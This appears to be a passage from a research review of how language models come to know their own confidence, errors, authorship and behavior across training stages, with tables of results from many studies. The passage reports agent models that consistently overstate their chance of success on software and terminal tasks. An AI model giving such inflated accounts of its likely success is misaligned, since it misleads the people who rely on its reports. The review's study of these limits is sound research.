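The early adapter worked almost as well at the end of pretraining as the late adapter did, although the model's weights had changed greatly in between. The late adapter worked poorly on the early checkpoint. Wang and colleagues suggest that features tend to persist once they have developed. An adapter trained early can only use features that already exist, while one trained late may rely on features that the early checkpoint lacks.

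If this is right, some of the information that supports confidence judgments exists after 10% of pretraining, and more develops later. But 10% of this run is about 590 billion tokens, almost twice the length of an entire Pythia run, so the information could have first appeared much earlier. The comparison also comes from a single training seed and uses all questions, including the many where difficulty alone is enough to predict whether the model will be correct. The early adapter may have learned mostly to judge difficulty, which hardly changes during pretraining. Repeating the comparison on contrast sets would show how much of the transferred signal concerns the model's own knowledge.

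### Asking for confidence in words

This information would be easier to use if a model could state it. Wang and colleagues left direct questions about confidence out of their main experiments because pretraining checkpoints answered them poorly in early trials.

Finished models are not necessarily much better. Yax and colleagues measured the near-zero correlation (.04) before confidence training across both base and post-trained models. All the models received the questions as plain text, without the chat format, which may have disadvantaged the post-trained models.

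The gap between information and report is clearest in a single small model. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, asked Gemma 3 4B trivia questions and had it state a percentage after each answer. It reported near-maximum confidence 97.7% of the time, although only 57.2% of its answers were right. These are the AUCs for separating its right answers from its wrong ones:

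| Source of the confidence | AUC |
|---|---|
| Stated percentage | .554 |
| Spread of the probabilities for the first token | .701 |
| Best of six probes | .837 |
| Stated percentage after confidence training | .774 |

For the confidence training, Cacioli had the model answer 2,000 questions ten times each and set the target confidence for each question by how many of the ten answers were right. Cacioli originally planned to train only on questions whose most common answer was right. Doing so lowered the AUC to .509, because nearly all the remaining targets were high and the model never learned when to be unsure. Training on all the questions produced the AUC of .774. When the same targets were shuffled among the questions, the AUC was .501, so learning the format was not enough.

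This second attempt was exploratory. The trained model's accuracy fell to 49.7%, and almost all the confidence levels it stated were either 5% or 95%. Still, the result shows that a small amount of SFT can turn a model's nearly uninformative confidence statements into fairly informative ones. If a developer's SFT data contains similar examples, verbalized confidence could appear at that stage even if the model acquired the underlying information much earlier. Ackerman also suspects that post-training plays a role, because models with similar capabilities differed in how well they could use their own confidence in his tests, which didn't rely on self-reports.

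### Confidence that follows consistency or accuracy

In Yax and colleagues' experiment, models' trained confidence first tracked how consistent their answers were. It tracked accuracy only later, and on familiar kinds of questions. In Qwen3.5-9B, where the difference was large, confidence on medical topics it hadn't trained on correlated .94 with consistency and .81 with accuracy. On arithmetic, which was familiar, confidence correlated .84 with consistency and .99 with accuracy.

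On the medical questions, the model never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the rate expected from guessing, but its real accuracy was often near zero because it consistently chose the same wrong option. A model that confidently answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia has no internal uncertainty that would lower its predicted accuracy.

A network's last layers are already preparing the probabilities from which consistency is calculated, which could make the consistency signal trivial. Yax and colleagues therefore retrained the models with the probe halfway through the network. The predictions became less accurate overall but still followed consistency, so the signal is available well before the output. On arithmetic, the predictions no longer followed accuracy more closely than consistency.

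Further training should affect the two signals differently. When a model learns a fact, its consistency on that question changes too, while anything it learned about its past accuracy goes out of date. Wang and colleagues' results only partly fit this expectation. On contrast sets, self-consistency generally did better than an earlier checkpoint judging the same answers, and adapters trained on earlier checkpoints beat that baseline less reliably. But on questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, those adapters reached an AUC of .821 on OLMo 3 7B's contrast sets, compared with .741 for self-consistency. The adapters had evidently learned something from the model's past accuracy that remained useful as the model changed.

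Developers can also choose which kind of calibration to train. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, distinguish factual calibration, where confidence matches accuracy, from faithful calibration, where it matches how consistently the model gives the same answer. If a model says that Australia's capital is Sydney 95% of the time, a stated confidence of 95% is faithful but factually far too high, because the capital is Canberra.

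Their method trains faithfulness with reinforcement learning. The model states a confidence for each sentence of its answer, then predicts what share of these confidences match its consistency. The quality of this prediction is:

Z = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)²

If the model predicts 80% and the actual share is 50%, Z is .91. For answers that are more faithful than average, training multiplies the part of the learning signal that rewards faithfulness by 1 + Z, so the model learns most from answers whose faithfulness it judged well. The researchers report improvements of up to 63% over standard reinforcement learning. Two models could therefore both learn to state their confidence during reinforcement learning, but their statements could measure different things. If a model was trained to be faithful, an evaluation that scores its statements only against accuracy could detect the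 ability later than it appeared, or miss it.

### Self-correction during pretraining

A model that notices its own mistakes while writing also shows some knowledge of what it got wrong. A 2025 study of OLMo 2 found this kind of self-correction during pretraining, although researchers often associate it with reinforcement learning, which produces models that stop to reconsider their reasoning. *Unveiling the Latent Directions of Reflection in Large Language Models* (2025) also cites earlier work as showing that reflection arises before SFT and reinforcement learning.

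Whether correcting mistakes counts as self-knowledge depends on whose mistakes they are. Researchers can insert an error into a chain of reasoning and let the model continue. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports that all the finished models it tested corrected some of the inserted errors, including models whose developers had not advertised such training. The errors still meaningfully reduced the accuracy of every model except DeepSeek R1.

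To correct a planted error, a model must detect that a step is wrong, but it doesn't need information about itself. Detecting its own errors may be harder, because whatever caused an error can also make it look right to the model. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning on examples with planted errors and their corrections did not teach models to correct the kinds of errors they made themselves, which is some evidence that the two skills differ.

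We therefore can't infer when a model starts recognizing its own errors from when it starts correcting planted ones. A better test would have each checkpoint continue from its own wrong answers, its own right answers and another model's wrong answers. Including right answers would show whether a checkpoint outputs "wait" even when nothing is wrong.

### Forecasting success on tasks

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the probability that a model knows a fact, such as the capital of France, from the probability that it succeeds at a task, such as fixing a bug by editing files and running tests. Success at the task depends on a long series of actions whose results the model can't fully foresee.

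Finished models forecast their success poorly and nearly always overestimate it. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, had Llama, GPT and Claude models estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks. They turned off extended reasoning so that a model couldn't solve the task in its hidden reasoning before forecasting. Every model was overconfident, though most did better than chance at telling the tasks they could solve from those they couldn't. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, and only the Claude models showed a trend toward better forecasts.

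The researchers also tested whether models learn from failure. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, which paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. They chose tasks so that the model could solve half of them, and accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average. Claude Sonnet 3.5 mostly became more cautious. It learned to accept only about half the contracts, and its profits rose, but its stated chance of success fell only a little and it got no better at telling which tasks it could solve.

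For AI agents, which work through a task in many steps, Kaddour and colleagues compared forecasts made at different times. They used 100 software tasks from SWE-bench Pro that require changes to several files. A second copy of the same model made the forecast, either from the task and the existing code or after it had also seen the proposed solution:

| Model | Actual success | Average forecast after the attempt | AUC before the attempt | AUC after the attempt |
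|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | .62 | .58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | .53 | .51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | .64 | .55 |

All three models made slightly better forecasts before the attempt than after they saw the solution, although with 100 tasks these differences could be due to chance. Plausible-looking solutions may have made the models too confident. In one example, a forecaster gave a 45% chance of success because the task required an exact setting name that it couldn't look up. After seeing the finished code, it raised this to 82%, but the code failed.

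A model's average forecast is a poor measure of its self-knowledge, as results from Claude Opus 4.5 show. Its average forecast fell from 58% a quarter of the way through the tasks to 17% at three quarters, below its actual success rate of 27%. It was no longer overconfident, but its AUC had fallen from .62 to .52, so its forecasts barely distinguished the attempts that would fail from those that would succeed.

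Similarly, rescaling GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts after the fact almost eliminated their calibration error, but it didn't make them more informative. A well-calibrated forecaster with an AUC of .58 would have to give a number fairly close to 35% for most tasks.

The forecasts may also reflect general optimism about AI agents more than knowledge of a particular model. Before the attempt, all three models predicted the same outcome on 87% of the tasks, counting any forecast above 50% as a prediction of success. Only 13% of these shared predictions were right.

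Other kinds of tasks give similar results. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to estimate their chance of success on tasks in a computer terminal. On the easier of two benchmarks, the average forecast exceeded the actual success rate by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2 and 38 points for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. On the harder benchmark, the models lowered their forecasts, but by less than their success rates fell. In *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), eight models acting as embodied agents initially forecast near-complete success. They lowered their forecasts as they worked, but the forecasts generally remained too high.

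### Forecasts across checkpoints

All of these forecasting studies used finished models. No study seems to track a model's forecasts of its own task success across training checkpoints, so we don't know whether this ability first appears in pretraining, SFT or reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues' work with contrast sets comes closest, but it covers factual questions and stops at the end of pretraining.

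A study of when this ability appears shouldn't use a fall in overconfidence as the sign, because overconfidence can fall while the model's forecasts stay the same. If post-training raises a model's actual success rate from 30% to 75%, a constant forecast of 80% goes from being 50 points too high to 5 points too high.

Short programming tasks would be a good start, because base models can attempt them and a program can check the results. Researchers could have each checkpoint attempt every task 20 times, then select tasks whose success rate changed substantially between two checkpoints, in either direction. If the model can predict its own success, its forecasts for those tasks should change in the same direction. To include early checkpoints, researchers could ask a plain question about whether the next attempt will pass and compare the probabilities the checkpoint gives "Yes" and "No". They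 could also have a similar model forecast the first model's success on the same tasks. If the similar model's forecasts are just as good, the checkpoint may have learned which tasks are hard without learning what it can do.

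## Measuring whether a model tells its own text from others'

A language model that is shown one of its earlier answers in a new conversation has no memory of writing it, so it can only go by the text. Within a conversation, it can also use the chat format's labels, which mark each message as coming from the user, the assistant or the system (the developer's instructions). A model may respond to the text or to the labels without being able to say who wrote what.

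### Three tests and their controls

In a reading test, researchers compare how confidently a model predicts each next token in its own text and in other models' texts. In a role test, they compare the model's activations when the same text appears in a conversation under different labels. In an authorship test, they ask the model who wrote the text.

| Test | What differs | What stays the same | What could look like self-recognition |
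|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | The author | The question answered and the role label | Text that any reader would find easy to predict |
| Role | The role label | Every word of the text | Extra formatting around assistant messages |
| Authorship | The author | The question answered and, ideally, the length | Choosing the longer, better or less human text, or usually answering "yes" |

A role test presents the same text under different role labels, so the text's length, quality and style can't explain the result, but the test also can't show that a model recognizes its own writing. In the main study of this kind, the researchers supplied all the texts, including those they labeled as the model's. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) instead keeps the assistant label and varies the author, asking models whether they wrote everything in their earlier turns or someone inserted part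 of it.

### Confidence on one's own text

G. and Lindsey measured a model's uncertainty about the next token by the entropy of its output probabilities:

H = −Σ p_v ln p_v

Here p_v is the probability of token v, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The entropy is 0 if the model is certain of the next token and about .69 nats if it splits its probability equally between two tokens. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a median entropy of .02 nats on its own chat answers and 1.74 on web pages, roughly the difference between one plausible next token and six. But chat answers and web pages differ in many ways besides who wrote them.

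For a fairer comparison, the researchers had Llama and four other models answer the same 20 questions, such as "How do vaccines work?" Llama then read all the answers, presented as assistant messages, as user messages or without a chat format. Its average entropy was lowest on its own answers in all three cases, and the gap was largest for assistant messages.

When all five models read each other's answers as assistant messages, each had its lowest entropy on its own answers. If Llama's answers were just easy to predict, every model should have had its lowest entropy on Llama's. The result also held when the researchers told all the models to write as a pirate or as a scientist.

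The gap grew with model size, from essentially zero at about 2 billion parameters to 0.1–0.4 nats at about 70 billion. A null result in a small model may therefore be weak evidence about the training stage.

### How low surprise could produce the gap

A model could be more confident on its own text than on others' without any concept of itself. The surprise of a token is −ln of the probability the model gave it. Suppose a model gives "sunny" a probability of 90% and "bright" 10% at some point in a sentence. Its average surprise there is 0.33 nats if the word is sampled from these probabilities, but 1.20 nats if the text is by an author who uses the two words equally often. The model's average surprise therefore tends to be lower on its own text than on text by someone with different habits.

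G. and Lindsey tested whether surprise affects later uncertainty. They added a single token to a fixed text, varied how likely that token was, and measured the entropy before (H) and after (H′). The relationship was roughly linear:

(H′ − H) / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + β

S is the surprise of the added token. The slope a was similar in the base model and the post-trained model, so a surprising token made both less certain about what came next. The constant β was close to 0 outside the chat format but strongly negative within it, so in a chat the post-trained model became more confident even after a token that was exactly as surprising as expected. Pushing its activations along the directions that represent surprise also changed the entropy, which is evidence that the model uses this information.

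This mechanism probably accounts for part of the gap. The model grows more confident when its predictions come true, which doesn't require it to represent who wrote the text. The gap still meets the definition of self-recognition used here, because the surprise depends on the model's own predictions.

### The gap at each training stage

OLMo 3 32B provides the only measurements by stage. G. and Lindsey compared each checkpoint's entropy on its own answers with its average entropy on other models' answers:

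| Stage | As an assistant message | As a user message | Without chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | No clear gap | No clear gap | No clear gap |
| SFT | Lower on own text | Higher on own text | Higher on own text |
| DPO | Lower on own text | Lower on own text | Lower on own text |
| RLVR | Gap widens | Gap widens more | Gap widens more |

The ability therefore first appears at SFT if the text is presented as an assistant message, and at DPO otherwise. Both stages come before RLVR, when the model first trains on its own output. G. and Lindsey suggest that post-training makes the model more confident on assistant messages, so its answers contain fewer surprises, which further increases its confidence.

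The missing gap in the base model is harder to interpret. Each checkpoint was tested on text it had generated itself, so both the model and the text changed between checkpoints. A base model may answer a question and then drift off topic, while the comparison texts were polished answers from finished assistants. That difference alone could make the base model's own text harder to predict, which would hide any advantage from having written it. A similar comparison with the Llama base model has a different flaw, because the answers treated as its own came from the post-trained version.

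A better design would test every checkpoint on the answers of every other checkpoint. If the base model is no more confident than the SFT checkpoint on text the base model wrote, the case for an onset at SFT becomes much stronger.

### An internal mark for the assistant's messages

The largest role test comes from Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* They placed short, neutral descriptions in a conversation as an assistant, user or system message, then measured the distances between the three resulting sets of activations. The distance ratio for the assistant role is:

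R_A = D_US / [(D_AU + D_AS) / 2]

D_US is the distance between the user and system versions, and D_AU and D_AS are the distances from the assistant version to each of them. R_A is D_US divided by the average of D_AU and D_AS, so it is low when the assistant version is far from the other two and they are close together. For example, if D_US is 1 and the other two distances are 4, R_A is .25, while the equivalent ratios for the user and system roles are 1.6. A layer counts as carrying the mark if R_A is the smallest of the three ratios for at least 80% of the test texts. A model counts as carrying the mark if at least one layer beyond the first third does.

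Of 25 finished models, 13 had the mark. The researchers then asked each model whether the message before the question came from "You (the AI assistant)", the user or the system. A model counted as recognizing its messages if it answered "you" at least 10 percentage points more often for assistant messages than for either of the others. Seven models did, and all seven had the mark:

| | Recognizes its messages | Does not |
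|---|---|---|
| Has the mark | 7 | 6 |
| Lacks the mark | 0 | 12 |

If the two properties were unrelated, the probability that all seven would fall among the 13 marked models would be 1,716/480,700, or about .004. This calculation treats the models as independent, although two of the seven are gpt-oss models and two belong to the Qwen3.8 family. "Recognizes" also covers very different levels of success. With written reasoning, gpt-oss-120b claimed 97% of its own messages and none of the others, while EXAONE-4.0.1-32B claimed 17% of its own, 3% of the user's and 5% of the system's.

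Chat formatting seems to help some models a great deal in recognizing their own messages, but recognition doesn't always require it. All seven models' chat templates add something to earlier assistant messages, such as an empty reasoning block. When the researchers removed that block for Qwen3.8-27B and had it answer without reasoning, its probability of claiming its messages fell from .79 to .10, and the mark remained in only 9 of 64 layers. With reasoning, the model still claimed 63% of its messages. Hiding the added tokens in the gpt-oss models weakened recognition only moderately. In another version of the test, where the message answered a user's request, Gemma-4-31B recognized its messages without any extra formatting.

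### Removing and adding the mark

Yuchen Li and colleagues also changed the mark directly. At each layer, they found the eight directions along which the assistant version of a text differed most from the user version. To remove the mark, they gave the assistant message the values that the same text had along those directions as a user message. To add it, they did the reverse. The table shows how much of the original difference in "you" answers each edit eliminated:

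| Model | "You" for assistant / user message | Removing the mark | Adding the mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | .80 / .04 | 100% | 65% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning | .97 / .00 | 99% | 71% |
| gpt-oss-20b | .77 / .00 | 99% | 60% |
| gpt-oss-120b | .99 / .00 | 97% | 52% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B | .41 / .09 | 130% | 126% |
| EXAONE-4.0.1-32B | .24 / .05 | 90% | 103% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | .38 / .00 | 100% | 9% |

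Removing the mark stopped the models from claiming their own messages, and adding it made them claim messages from the user. Editing eight random directions had much smaller effects. The models could still multiply two numbers or find the last number in the message, so the edits hadn't simply damaged them.

The mark also affected behavior when the model wasn't asked about authorship. In a guessing game, one message announced that its writer had chosen a secret number. The model should wait for a guess if the message came from the assistant, and guess if it came from the user. Removing the mark from the assistant's announcement made gpt-oss-20b wait 36 to 53 percentage points less often, depending on the instructions. Adding the mark to a user's announcement made it wait 56 to 72 points more often. The effects were smaller in some other models, but no edit shifted the choice of role in the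 opposite direction.

### Why a prerequisite need not come first

These experiments support the claim that a model's ability to recognize its own messages depends on the mark. No model had this ability without the mark, and removing the mark removed the ability. But all the models had finished training, so the experiments can't show when either property appeared.

The mark and recognition could have appeared together. A model might also have first answered the question another way, such as by reading the word "assistant" in the label, and come to rely on the mark later. The six models with only the mark may have developed it first, or they may have learned to recognize their messages and then lost the ability. If recognition requires the mark throughout training, the mark can't appear after recognition, but that requirement needs testing at earlier checkpoints.

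Yuchen Li and colleagues propose comparing checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning in which the model acts as an agent. An agent has to keep its own records separate from user messages and tool output. The mark doesn't come from the architecture alone, since Qwen3.8-27B has it but Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B, which share its architecture, do not.

The usual checkpoint suites may be poor places to look for either property. The finished OLMo 2 7B, OLMo 2 13B and Apertus 8B models had neither, although OLMo 2 13B would count as having the mark if the threshold were loosened to 70% of texts. The study did not include OLMo 3, so testing its final model would be an easy first step.

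### Saying who wrote a text

Whether models can name their own writing is still contested, as Blandfort and Pawar note. The best-known comparison of a base model with its chat version comes from Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*. In one of their tests, the model saw a single text and answered whether it had written it. The researchers counted a success when "Yes" was more probable after the model's own text than after a matching human text, so a general tendency to answer "yes" made no difference:

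| Source of the texts | Chat model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| News articles (CNN) | 57.2% | 50.0% |
| News articles (BBC) | 61.0% | 50.3% |
| Wikipedia tasks | 52.3% | 49.5% |
| Continuations of varied texts | 65.8% | 48.5% |

The chat model scored above chance (50%) on all but the Wikipedia tasks, while the base model never did. The ability therefore seems to appear during post-training in Llama 3 8B, though the comparison doesn't show at which stage.

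When the model had to choose between two texts, it could initially distinguish its own from those of several other models. But its texts were often longer, and most of this success disappeared after the researchers cut all texts to the same length. It could still distinguish its texts from human ones. The base model also used length, but it tended to attribute the longer texts to someone else. It could evidently compare the texts but not identify which kind it would have produced.

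Two studies found no reliable self-recognition. In one, *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (Davidson, Surkov and colleagues, 2024), ten models wrote "security questions" whose answers should help them identify themselves. The models answered the questions without knowing their purpose, then tried to pick out their own answers. Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, but GPT-3.5 chose its own over Claude's only about 30% of the time. Weaker models generally picked stronger models' answers. The models chose similarly when asked which answer they preferred, so they seem to have been picking the best answer rather than recognizing their own.

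Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, gave ten models 1,000 texts of about 100 words and 1,000 of about 500 words. Each model had written a tenth of the texts. When asked yes or no whether they had written a text, the models averaged 82% accuracy on the shorter texts and 72% on the longer ones, while always answering "no" would have scored 90%. When asked to name the author from a list of ten, they were right only about 10% of the time, as expected from guessing.

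Accuracy below 90% doesn't rule out some self-recognition. Suppose a model says "yes" to 40% of its own texts and 15% of the others. It can tell them apart to some degree, and if both groups counted equally it would score 62.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. But its accuracy on this test would be 80.5%, which is still below 90%. Naming the author is also difficult because a model has to know its own name. On the longer texts, 97.7% of the answers named a GPT or Claude model, and in one case GPT-5 reasoned that GPT-5 had not been released.

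The positive and null results differ mainly in the comparison text. An assistant's writing is easier to tell apart from a person's than from another assistant's, because post-training gives many models a similar style. The self-recognition task in AwarenessBench, from Li and colleagues, also compares the model's text with a human's. A good score on such a test could mean that a model recognizes AI writing in general.

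| Study | Comparison text | Finding | Other explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ackerman and Panickssery | Human | Modest success | Recognizing AI text |
| Ackerman and Panickssery | Other models | Little success at equal length | Length, before trimming |
| Davidson and colleagues | Other models | No consistent success | Choosing the best answer |
| Bai and colleagues | Other models | No consistent success | Reluctance to say "yes"; not knowing one's name |

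A model that always picks the better text, whether or not it wrote it, would give especially misleading results in a study of checkpoints. If each checkpoint writes better text than the last while the comparison texts stay the same, the model's accuracy will start below chance and end above it, which would look like the onset of self-recognition. Researchers can check for this bias by asking each checkpoint which text it prefers, and by including pairs in which the other author's text is better.

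Fine-tuning a model to recognize its own text needs a similar control. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (2026) includes one in which some models are trained to identify another model's text as their own. If a checkpoint learns this just as easily, success after ordinary fine-tuning is weak evidence that it already had information about its own style.

### Explicit reports and low surprise

Llama 3 8B apparently did not judge authorship by how predictable it found a text. Its answers correlated only weakly with predictability, and in most cases it would have done better by relying on predictability alone. G. found further evidence in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The model classified its own one-sentence summaries as its own with a probability of about .85 to .88, but it classified famous passages, such as those from the Declaration of Independence, as not its own, even though it predicted them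 with great confidence.

G. and Lindsey used a different method to study explicit reports. They asked the same model to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, but began its answer with "Haggis is". The instructions warned that the opening might be written for the model and asked it to say at the end whether this had happened. For the five topics where short openings reliably triggered detection, the model gave "prefilled" a probability of .56 to .99.

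The researchers then replaced the stored activations for the request with those from a prompt that asked about haggis directly. The opening now matched the stored request, and the probability that the model disowned it fell below .01 for four topics and to .16 for the fifth. The reverse replacement made the model disown openings it had chosen freely. The relevant information was outside the directions for entropy and surprise. The model seems to compare its answer with a stored intention when it gives its verdict. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* proposes the same explanation for Claude's ability to disown inserted text.

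A model's lower entropy on its own text and its ability to correctly report which text it wrote can therefore have different causes, and they could appear at different points in training. G. and Lindsey identified the training stage only for the entropy gap, so explicit reports in OLMo 3 still need a separate test.

### The Assistant as the author the model recognizes

Even when a model correctly answers "did you write this?", it is unclear whether "you" refers to the network or to the character it is playing. G. had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct write summaries as 22 characters, such as a librarian, a dragon and a pirate. The model then judged whether it had written them, both as each of these characters and as the ordinary Assistant. As the Assistant, it claimed the librarian's summaries with a probability of .89 but the pirate's with only .05, although the same network had written both. It also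 confidently claimed summaries written by its base model. The model seems to recognize text that the Assistant could have written, whether or not the model actually wrote it.

For the Assistant, the following difference predicted these judgments well:

ΔH_p = H_Assistant(text of p) − H_p(text of p)

The measure is how much more uncertain the model is when reading character p's text as the Assistant than when reading it as p. The larger this difference, the less likely the model was to claim the text (correlation −.81 across the 22 characters). The equivalent difference failed to predict what the model claimed when playing characters unlike the Assistant. As a pirate, the model claimed the dragon's text with a probability of .97, but as a dragon it claimed the pirate's with a probability of only .30. For these characters, the best predictor was how much more certain the model was when reading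 the text as the character than as the Assistant. G. also tried other characters in place of the Assistant, but none worked as well across all the characters.

G. suggests one possible explanation, that the model, in character, weighs "I wrote this" against "the Assistant wrote this". The evidence for this hypothesis is correlational and comes from one model. If the hypothesis is right, full self-recognition of this kind can't exist before the model has a default Assistant to compare with.

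### What pretraining contributes

Parts of the Assistant may exist much earlier. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for directions in the activations of OLMo 3 7B that correspond to four traits: evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor. At each checkpoint, they had the model continue stories about a character with and without the trait and took the average difference in activations. Usable directions appeared after 0.22% of pretraining, or roughly 13 billion tokens. Adding these early directions to the finished Instruct model's activations still made it express the traits. However, the directions kept changing, and humor developed much later than evil.

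This is good evidence that post-training builds on representations of character that already exist. But the researchers didn't test for the Assistant, and a model can portray a sycophant without treating any character as itself.

*Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) traced first-person language about being an AI across 34 checkpoints of Pythia-410M and 32 base checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B. Each checkpoint continued prompts about inner life, some written as direct questions and some as stories about a chatbot. Only 62 of Pythia's 42,500 continuations contained such language, all by accident. In OLMo 2, it was absent after a billion training tokens, present by 147 billion, and rare from then on. 74% of the cases came from the chatbot stories. The base model had learned to write dialogue for an AI character but rarely spoke as one when asked directly.

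SFT changed this abruptly:

| OLMo 2 1B | Base model | SFT | DPO | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations with first-person AI language | 1.8% | 31.1% | 33.5% | 33.8% |
| Same, without the chat format | 1.8% | 7.1% | 5.5% | 5.2% |

The new voice probably comes from the training data. The phrase "as an AI language model" occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in the pretraining collection Šekrst searched, a close proxy for OLMo 2's, but about 2,664 times per billion in the SFT data. The voice also depends heavily on the chat format, much as the entropy gap in OLMo 3 first appeared only in assistant messages.

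Other comparisons find more continuity between base and tuned models. Maczan compared eight base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that tuning increased self-referential text 2.4 times, but the base models already produced far more of it than in control conditions. *As a Language Model* (2026) also tested eight pairs and found that removing the chat format from the tuned models lowered the rate of disclaimers from .53 to .36, while self-reference remained common. The models in these studies, from families such as Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral, have at least 1 billion parameters, and their pretraining data may contain more assistant text than Pythia's. The studies also count different things, since a model can discuss its own processes without calling itself an AI.

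Self-reference should not be used to measure self-recognition, because a model can write "as an AI" in every answer and still be unable to tell its answers from another assistant's. The pretraining evidence makes it plausible that supervised fine-tuning selects and strengthens a character the base model could already portray, but it doesn't show that any base model recognizes its own text.

Base models are hard to test partly because they have no consistent author to recognize. Researchers could supply one by giving each pretraining checkpoint a detailed description of a character and having it write and read under that description. G. and Lindsey found that Llama's entropy was lower when it read a text as the character who had written it. The effect was strong after post-training and much weaker in the base model, but they used text from the post-trained model. Repeating the experiment with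 each checkpoint's own writing would show whether post-training creates this sensitivity or strengthens one that began earlier.

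## Measuring whether a model can predict and describe its own behavior

A model that can predict and describe its own behavior can tell a user what it would answer to a question, why it made a choice, or how often it gives in to people who insist on a wrong answer. No study seems to have followed this ability through pretraining. The evidence on timing comes from fine-tuning experiments, in which researchers teach a model a behavior and check when the model can report that behavior, and from one comparison of OLMo 3's training stages.

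### Self-prediction and cross-prediction

The best-known test of self-prediction comes from *Looking Inward* (2024), which asked a model to suppose it had received some prompt, such as a list of animals to continue, and to give the second character of its reply. If the model would reply "cat", the right answer is "a". The paper asked about a property of the reply because a model could produce the reply itself by ignoring the question and continuing the list. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning first.

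At first, models did about as well as if they had always guessed the most common answer. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behavior and tested it on new kinds of prompts. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. To find out whether this required privileged access, they trained a second model on the same facts about the first:

| Model to predict | Its own accuracy | The other model's accuracy |
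|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted itself better than the other did, so a difference in general capability can't explain the result. GPT-4o's predictions of Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 training examples. GPT-3.5, the weakest model, had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points.

The models also learned to better predict the probabilities of their possible answers, although the training examples contained only the most likely answer. For example, if a model continues a list with "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should predict a 70% chance that the second character is "a". Llama's average error in these probabilities for animal lists fell from 23.0 to 8.7 after training. Training on another model's behavior reduced it only to 21.3.

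The researchers suggest that the model simulates itself, computing its reply internally and then extracting the second character. That would explain why the models could not predict features of longer replies, such as the sentiment of a movie review they would write or the name of a story's main character. The advantage also disappeared for sycophancy. Llama correctly predicted whether it would change its answer after a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o correctly predicted Llama's behavior 76.5% of the time. The trained models also did not consistently improve on other tests of self-knowledge.

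The advantage appeared only after extensive training, so it might not exist in ordinary models. Naphade and colleagues therefore tested finished models without fine-tuning them. Among other tasks, models had to predict a particular word of their own reply and which side of a moral dilemma they would choose after reasoning in writing. The researchers selected tasks on which models gave very different replies, so that general knowledge of AI assistants would help little. On average, models predicted their own behavior better than other models predicted it (p = .021).

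### Near-twins as outsiders

A model may predict itself well only because no other model in the comparison is as similar to it. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, addressed this with 21 open models, including versions of OLMo 2 that differed only in their random seed. For pairs of sentences that differed in a small grammatical detail, they measured which sentence each model found more probable and asked the model which was better English. If a model uses its own probabilities to answer, its answers should match those probabilities better than they match a nearly identical model's.

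Models predicted similar models better than dissimilar ones, but they predicted themselves no better than they predicted similar models. A second experiment, on choosing the next word of a text, had the same result. A model's answers about grammar correlated only weakly with its own probabilities, never above .25.

However, "Which sentence is better English?" is a question about English, and a model can answer it correctly from learned rules of grammar without using its own probabilities. The result is strong evidence that models don't automatically draw on those probabilities, but weaker evidence about what they do when asked explicitly about themselves. The researchers also acknowledge that larger or closed models might do better.

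*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* offers an interpretation that fits both sets of results. Models predict their own behavior better than other models do because they have access to their own learned concepts, but this doesn't show that they are aware of their own processing. A nearly identical model would share most of those concepts and so most of the advantage.

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) describes training Llama and Qwen models to predict and explain their own or each other's behavior. Even though the models came from different families, neither had a consistent advantage on its own behavior. Success depended at least as much on how capable the explaining model was as on whether it was explaining itself. A study of checkpoints therefore needs a comparison model about as capable as the checkpoint being tested. If no model trained from a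 second seed exists, a neighboring checkpoint from the same run would do.

### Choosing first, reporting later

The clearest evidence that behavior can come before the ability to report it is from Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*. They invented 100 characters, each with hidden preferences about one kind of object. Gregor Samsa, for example, had preferences about washing machines. Five random weights between −100 and 100 determined how much each attribute, such as noise or price, mattered to a character. The value of an object x was:

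U(x) = Σ pᵢ × (xᵢ − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ)

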